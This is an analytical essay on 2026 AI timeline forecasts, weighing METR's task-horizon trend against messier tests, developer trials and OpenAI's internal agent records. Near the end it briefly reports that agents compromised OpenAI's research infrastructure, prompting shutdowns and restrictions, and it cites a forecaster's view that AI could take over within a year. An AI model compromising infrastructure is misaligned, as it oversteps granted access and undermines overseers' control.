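Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made the largest change on 10 November. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which fits taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% in even their most aggressive model forecast.

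The horizon had little to do with this revision. METR's 3.6-month doubling time, published ten days later, was close to the four months Kokotajlo had assumed since April. The simple extrapolations in the update's summary all extend other trends, such as coding uplift, the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic, and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments). Their dates run from July 2027 to mid-2028.

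Lifland and colleagues also kept their old model and selected the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. This procedure is hard to trust because it relies on the part of the model that Lifland and colleagues had thought least likely. If the model gave the November result less than a 4% chance because its structure is wrong, the selected runs share that fault. The update discusses why the model failed but reaches no firm conclusion.

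METR's estimate is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is therefore weak support for changing a forecast by two years.

Some of those who took the assessment seriously drew narrower conclusions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that runaway acceleration would follow. He argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress immediately, but not that it will do so later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration.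 He also points out that evidence about automating AI research does not show how quickly such an AI could match experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect.

Others changed their forecasts as much as the AI Futures Project did, or more. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

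### The wider record

Forecasts about AI in general, like most forecasts of the horizon, have tended to underestimate progress. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

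Todd's forecasts for mathematics and programming were far too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were more bullish than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

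Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, much as Cotra did a year later. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, and the second rise is easy to mistake for a sudden jump.

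These results are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests. The forecasts for the horizon, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all depended on whether the faster growth would continue, so anyone who got that wrong would have missed on all three. These measures also all use tasks with answers that a program can check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. But revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for, grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

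### Whether forecasters followed the evidence

METR's trend was much steadier than the opinions people based on it. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, even though it was right on the existing capabilities trend. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin spent early 2026 preparing an explanation of why experts expected AGI later, but the mood reversed before he could publish it.

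Greenblatt's estimates swung the same way. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered it to 15% in August, then put it at perhaps 26% in the Redwood Research post in the spring of 2026. The cut was reasonable to the extent that GPT-5 had ruled out the fastest scenario. A reader asked at the time whether he was over-updating on a single model, and the later results suggest that he was. He acknowledged his misses, writing that he had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be only about 4 times those on METR's suite, while the ratio now looked more like 20.

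A commenter on *interpreting the metr time horizons post* offers a good test of consistency. Anyone who would have moved their AGI date later if METR had estimated that AI was 20 years from month-long tasks should have moved it earlier when the estimate was five years, or perhaps two and a half. Cotra and Greenblatt pass, since each published a number and said publicly when events had overtaken it. The commenter who predicted a levelling-off in tdko's thread also admitted that it had not happened yet. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast in both directions and published its own grades, but it has also changed its curve and which predictions it scores, so it is hard to say how well its original forecast did.

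Its latest forecast will also be hard to score. Since August its dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would leave the forecast untested. The milestone also depends on what a company would prefer, which outsiders can't observe. An AI company that still employs hundreds of researchers in December 2027 might keep them for legal or commercial reasons, or because AI can't yet replace them. To make the forecast testable, the forecasters would have to state now what outsiders should see by then.

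## Controlled tests on messier and less checkable tasks

Forecasts of automated AI research have to allow extra time for the gap between benchmark tasks and real research, and METR's chart does not show how large that gap is. Several experiments since 2025 have tried to measure part of it by giving agents messy tasks, which have unclear goals, depend on a lot of prior context, involve other people or lack an automatic check of success.

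Agents could do worse on messy tasks but improve just as fast, or they could also improve more slowly. Slower improvement would delay long task horizons much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving the starting horizon delays a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a lag of about two years. Self-driving was improving more slowly, at well under one doubling a year, so it would fall further behind software over time.

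### Messiness within METR's task suite

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that tend to make real work harder. Two contractors and a researcher judged, for example, whether the agent could undo its mistakes, whether the environment changed by itself, and whether the task gave the agent a way to check its answer. Each property that applied added one point. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

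Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. On GPT-5's fitted curve, making a task 1.5 times as long would lower the success rate from 50% to 42%. At the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, models would offset that drop in about two months.

The rate of improvement did not seem to depend on messiness. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. Horizons may still have grown at different rates, because the success curve is S-shaped. With GPT-5's slope, for example, a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the horizon by 14, while a rise from 30% to 70% multiplies it by 8. The messier half started lower, so its horizon would, if anything, have grown faster.

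This is fairly good evidence against a plateau on mildly messy tasks up to 2025. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the suite had no tasks as messy as a research paper. If the penalty of 8 percentage points per point of messiness continued from the average task to a score of 9, a 50% success rate would fall to 3%, equivalent to a horizon about 65 times shorter. If each point instead shortened the horizon by the same factor of 1.5, the horizon would be about 10 times shorter. The delay would be nearly two years under the first assumption and one year under the second, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Kwa and colleagues also chose the properties partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, so the penalty may be too large for later models.

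A small experiment with file names shows how hard it is to predict the effect of messiness. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. In the messier version, METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave a vaguer description of where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase. The document was called the "ARA report", so o1 found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase in the prompt, it searched more broadly.

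*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, looked for simple properties that would explain where agents do best. It considered Greenblatt's suggestion that they excel at software tasks that take little effort to check and need few new ideas. The post found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, though its author attributes this mainly to limits in the data and analysis. A messiness score is therefore a rough guide to which tasks agents will find difficult.

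### Code that passes its tests but isn't usable

METR's automatic scoring can check whether code runs correctly, but it usually doesn't check whether the code is documented, readable and consistent with the rest of the project. In August 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is usable as a whole. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use. Even those that passed had gaps in their own tests or documentation, or other quality problems.

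The agent's work still had some value, since METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. If a user plans to check and correct the code, the automatic score is a better measure of its usefulness than a holistic score of zero, but the holistic score matters more when an agent works without supervision. With one model and 18 tasks, the comparison could measure the gap between the two scores in early 2025 but not whether it was growing.

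Holistic scores depend on the judge, and Kwa and colleagues had some evidence about how much. They gave three models a few issues from METR's own code and had people grade the results as they would a colleague's work. Scores from different maintainers had a correlation of 88% to 91%. Scores from outside contractors agreed much less, with a correlation of 50% to 60%. Judgement can therefore be fairly consistent if the judges know the project well. One of the models' worst results was on the issue the maintainers found simplest, adding short comments to ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed all 30 attempts.

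METR ran a larger study of this kind in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, the public benchmark of software fixes. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR adjusted the agents' results for this.

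The effect on a horizon could be large. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even a model that passed every test would have only a 50% chance of acceptance, so no model would have an 80% horizon. The rejection rate probably varies with task length and model, so no single correction factor can convert a test-based horizon into a merge-based one.

The study's evidence about rates is less favourable to the trend than the messiness scores. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, though METR regarded this as only suggestive. Percentage points are again an awkward unit, since a score half as high will normally gain fewer points even if the underlying horizon grows equally fast. METR warns against a naive reading of benchmark scores. However, the agents had no chance to revise their code after a review, as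 human contributors usually do, so the rejections don't establish a fixed limit on what agents can do with feedback.

### Trials with software developers

If agents' output needs correction, its value depends on how much time it saves the person correcting it. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools, and when allowed, developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

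With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This gap is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains from AI. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested were far weaker than today's.

The result was also less at odds with METR's chart than it seemed. The tasks took the developers about two hours each, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about one hour. But the developers knew their code extremely well, unlike the contractors whose times set the task lengths on the chart. If those contractors were 5 to 18 times slower on these tasks, as they were on METR's own code, a two-hour task would count as 10 to 36 hours on the chart, which is too long to expect a model with a one-hour horizon to do it reliably.

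METR began a follow-up in late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI (95% interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result alone rules out that AI had no effect. METR still concluded that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw estimates.

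The reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have been randomly assigned to do those tasks without it. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for 40% of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

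Many developers had also started running several agents at once. The developer does something else while an agent works, so a task's start-to-finish time no longer measures how much of the developer's time it took. METR considers the original design unreliable for both reasons. The two trials suggest that AI became more useful to experienced developers during 2025, but they can't provide a growth rate to compare with the task horizon's.

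METR's newest design avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

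This is direct evidence that a newer model helps people more on a research task than an older one did. But the pilot doesn't compare either model with working unaided, and it covers a single task with a result that anyone can measure with a clock. A ratio of times can also exaggerate a difference in results. If the Opus group improved little in its last few hours, the Fable group would have needed only a slightly better script to reach the same point hours earlier. The pilot also doesn't test the harder case, where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

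### Tasks that need judgement

Epoch AI's warning about reasoning models suggests progress may be slower on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

METR's 2026 tests of individual models show weaker performance on more open-ended tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

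The same contrast persisted in the autumn. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Much of the evidence came from a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. METR drafted these conclusions, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

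Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, which reported the 3.6-month doubling time, included two more systematic comparisons. Agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same length, but the horizon doubled at a similar rate on both. The 2025 messiness scores showed the same pattern with much weaker models and shorter tasks. A steady gap like this does not count as a failure to transfer.

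On tasks where feedback is slow or unclear, agents still trailed experts. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a large part of its own researchers' work, and had those researchers grade the designs. A year earlier, the best designs had been "clearly below the bar". Designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

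The grades and the verdict on usefulness are compatible if a design can meet a grader's standards without being one that METR would want to run. The verdict matters more to anyone who expects AI to replace researchers soon, because an organisation gains little from a proposal it would not carry out. For the question of growth, the rise in the grades is more relevant. Models clearly improved at designing evaluations over the year, so progress on this task did not stall completely.

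But the grades can't show whether the improvement was as fast as on METR's chart. Unlike horizons, they have no unit, so the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could correspond to one doubling or to five. If a model is still just above the bar next year, it may have stopped improving or may have improved by an amount the grades are too coarse to show.

In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. This kind of test is easier to repeat than the design task, because the human ratings already exist and METR can compare every new model with them. Its weakness is that it measures only agreement with human raters, so a model that noticed a flaw they had missed would get a lower score.

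Another METR task, Sunlight, requires an agent to do open-ended research and write a report on it. METR (2026) used it in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. The task is closer to a researcher's daily work than scoring arguments is, but someone has to read and assess each report, so building up results for many models takes a lot of work.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, forecasts of automated research will lack reliable trends for the tasks that matter most to them.

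### Freelance projects and research proposals

Two tests from outside METR have people's judgement as their standard and have measured models more than once. Their results point in opposite directions.

The first test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

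In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a very large increase for 13 months on projects whose finished products a program can't score.

A rough calculation makes these scores comparable with METR's horizons. Suppose that every project takes the median time of 11.5 hours and that success falls with length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's suite. Each score then implies a 50% horizon for freelance projects:

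| Agent | Success rate | Implied freelance horizon | Comparable horizon on METR's suite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 8 minutes | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 26-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 21% | 2.3 hours | 40 hours | 17-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 7.5 hours | 43 hours (trend line) | 6-fold |

The implied horizon doubled every 3.2 months if GPT-6 Astra is the endpoint, and every 2.3 months if Fable 5.2 is. Horizons on freelance projects were much shorter than on METR's suite, but they grew at least as fast, and the gap seems to have narrowed. The October 2025 figure is the least certain, because 2.5% is only six projects. If the true figure was 5%, the doubling time would be 4.6 months for GPT-6 Astra and 2.9 months for Fable 5.2, still much shorter than the seven months that would suggest a stall.

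Part of the increase may come from models learning to handle more types of file, rather than from longer horizons. Many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models, and an agent that can't inspect such files will fail even on short projects. When a new model can handle them, many projects become feasible at once. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team, so it tests judgement about the finished product more than the ability to find out what someone wants. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that rapid growth extends to paid work that only people can assess.

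The second test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures whether a model can recognise promising research. The model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model in August 2026 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time.

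In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. Three months is most of a doubling on METR's chart, and models made large gains on checkable tasks over the same period.

These results don't establish a reversal. With 92 pairs, a model that only guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The August result was at the upper edge of that range, so it may have been partly luck, and a newer model could score ten points lower without being any worse. The test is still precise enough to show that the newer models had not come close to the human level, because a model that agreed with the experts 77% of the time would hardly ever score near 50%.

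TASTE therefore contradicts the view that judging research proposals improves automatically as task horizons grow, at least over a few months, but it can't distinguish slow improvement from none. A test would need about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that agrees with experts 60% of the time and one that agrees 70% of the time, if the two models' errors were independent. That is nearly four times as many pairs as TASTE has, and experts would have to assess each one.

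## Records of real work inside AI companies

Having experts grade an agent's work is slow and expensive, but AI companies also have records of the research tasks their staff give to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) describes how the company analyses these records, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) has newer figures. The tasks come from real research, so they are just as messy. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so a change in the success rate can come from better agents or from different choices.

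### How OpenAI counted successes

The September analysis covered most use of coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success rates over time also left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

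The classifier's mistakes could hide some of the progress. If it misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a rise in the true success rate from 16% to 45% would show up as a rise from 23% to 46%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the result in either direction. If 30% of tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the overall rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Agents probably do worse than average when nobody can tell whether they succeeded, so the true rate is more likely in the lower part of that range.

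OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two reports' success rates don't form a single series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

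Agents can do considerably more with some help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, but others may only supply information that the researcher left out of the request. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so counting only the successes that needed no intervention is a harsher standard than METR's.

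This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A curve through October's two success rates gives agents only about a 17% chance of completing a 24-hour task without help. The announcement and this estimate can both be true because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate.

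### What researchers delegate

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If the two kinds of task were equally long and success rates fell with task length as they did for GPT-5 on METR's suite, the agents' horizon would be about 19 times longer for monitoring than for inference code.

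With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Its September report listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January, but it measured use in tokens, the units of text that models process, and did not show how the mix changed among tasks of a given length.

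Researchers may also have started delegating harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder three-hour tasks than before. Running a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

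Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the success rates. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The increase in spending partly reflects more expensive models, and running time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

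OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they value the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. This shows that researchers find agents very useful, but their answers may not reliably measure speed-up, because software developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited people with those ideas. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

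### How far the records fall below METR's trend

The success rates can be turned into a horizon if they are first converted to log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

On METR's curve, L falls by the same amount each time a task's length doubles, about 0.57 for GPT-5. OpenAI's two groups of tasks are one doubling apart, with midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. In October, L was −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46.

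A 50% success rate corresponds to L = 0. At 2.8 hours, L is −0.16, so the task has to be about a third of a doubling shorter to reach 0, which gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. With GPT-5's slope, the horizon is 2.3 hours based on the shorter tasks and 2.7 hours based on the longer ones. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 2.5 hours. METR's trend line was at about 35 hours in October, 13 to 16 times these estimates.

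Naam found much larger gaps by comparing 80% horizons, using OpenAI's data and Google's figures on how its own staff use AI. Google published those figures in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Because the two results are similar, the gap is less likely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's records, though both companies' data may share the same weaknesses.

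Naam estimated the benchmark horizons indirectly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. He converted each model's score into the METR horizon that normally corresponds to it, rather than using METR's measurements of the models. For the models in the companies' data, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also compared both companies' figures with the best model available on 1 September, which had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by his estimate, and the gaps rose to 133 times and 177 times.

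The larger pair of ratios is probably much too high. On 1 September, METR's trend line for the *50%* horizon was at about 26 hours. The 80% horizon was 5 times shorter than the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and 10 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, so METR's method would more likely have given between 2.6 and 5 hours. The table shows how much the gap depends on this choice:

| Comparison | Success rate | Benchmark horizon | Horizon in real work | Gap |
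|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, same models, OpenAI | 80% | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33-fold |
| Naam, same models, Google | 80% | 6.2 hours | 9 minutes | 41-fold |
| Naam, best model on 1 September, OpenAI | 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133-fold |
| Naam, best model on 1 September, Google | 80% | 26.7 hours | 9 minutes | 177-fold |
| METR's trend line scaled to 80%, OpenAI | 80% | 2.6 to 5 hours | 12 minutes | 13- to 25-fold |
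| METR's trend line, OpenAI in October | 50% | 35 hours | 2.2 to 2.7 hours | 13- to 16-fold |

Comparisons that use METR's own trend line put the gap at OpenAI between 13 and 25. Naam is right that agents do far worse at delegated research than most readers would expect from the chart. But the most striking versions of his claim depend on a reconstructed benchmark horizon several times longer than METR's data support.

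### What could explain the gap

The 15-fold gap may exist because OpenAI and METR measure different people's time. On METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code well, this difference could in principle explain the whole gap. It probably explains less, because METR's comparison used only a few issues, and familiarity with the code matters less for some delegated tasks, such as watching a training run.

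Naam's addendum considers another objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that can't be fixed, or to use a system it can't access. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite, but a company's records will include them. If 20% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate beyond the very shortest tasks. Removing those tasks from the October figures would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1 and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, which would shrink the gap at 80% success from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a substantial part of that gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

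The research that OpenAI's staff delegate may also be harder than METR's tasks, because much of it is probably messier. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

A final objection is that OpenAI and Google may be behind Anthropic. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To count as leading a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure also depends on how much work people choose to give Claude, so it is not a success rate, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents have a longer horizon in real work.

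### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap would only delay long horizons in real work, so Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

The 50% horizon gives a different picture. Between March and October, L rose by 1.05 for two-to-four-hour tasks and by 1.28 for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If s is the drop in L for each doubling of task length, and it stays the same over the seven months, then

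doubling time = 7 · s / (rise in L)

The result depends heavily on s:

| Slope used | Drop in L per doubling of length | Doubling time from 2-to-4-hour tasks | Doubling time from 4-to-8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite | 0.42 | 2.8 months | 2.3 months |
| GPT-5 on METR's suite | 0.57 | 3.8 months | 3.1 months |
| OpenAI's records in March | 0.69 | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |
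| A much steeper curve | 1.0 | 6.7 months | 5.5 months |

GPT-5's slope is a reasonable choice because it is almost exactly the average of the slopes in OpenAI's own data, 0.69 for March and 0.46 for October. With that slope, the 50% horizon in delegated research doubled about as fast as METR's, which doubled every 3.6 months, and the gap between the two horizons was roughly constant.

But the slope in OpenAI's data didn't stay constant. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Fitting a separate curve to each month gives very different growth at the two success rates:

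| Horizon in OpenAI's records | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So Naam's slow growth and the fast growth in the first table can both come from the same records. Agents got much better at tasks of several hours, which they used to fail most of the time. If the fitted curves are right, agents got only slightly better at avoiding failures on short tasks. The second result matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because a task the agent fails one time in five still needs checking.

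However, the 80% horizons are very uncertain. They are 13 and 16 minutes, far below the two-hour tasks used to calculate them, so small errors in the measured success rates change them a lot. If the true rates for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 14% in March and 34% in October, rather than 13% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled in less than six months. If they were 12% and 36%, it would have shrunk. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

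The curve can also flatten without any change in reliability. If researchers began giving agents more tasks that were impossible or badly specified, agents would fail even short tasks more often, which would hold down the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon kept rising. On METR's suite, where nobody chooses what to delegate, the 80% horizon has also grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, though that difference may be mostly noise. If the difference is real, an extrapolation that assumes equal growth will exaggerate how fast the gap is widening.

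Naam's four months also include a disruption at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. From 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. If that restriction kept some researchers from using Astra for ordinary tasks, the success rate would have grown more slowly for a reason unrelated to the best model's abilities.

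A transfer failure, as defined earlier, requires the horizon in real work to take at least twice as long to double as the horizon on the suite, over at least a year. At 50% success, the doubling time of 5 months in real work is about 1.4 times METR's 3.6 months, well short of that standard. At 80% success, the doubling time of 19 months would easily meet the standard if it lasted, but seven months of data and such a fragile extrapolation are not enough to establish it. Even at 50% success, the ratio between the two horizons would double in a little over a year if both doubling times held.

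### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's research can speed up a great deal even if its agents have short horizons. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and spends 20 minutes checking each result. At a 46% success rate, they get nearly 14 hours of finished work for 3 hours and 20 minutes of checking. This works only if failures are easy to spot and the tasks were worth doing, but it shows why research speed has to be measured separately from agents' horizons.

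METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

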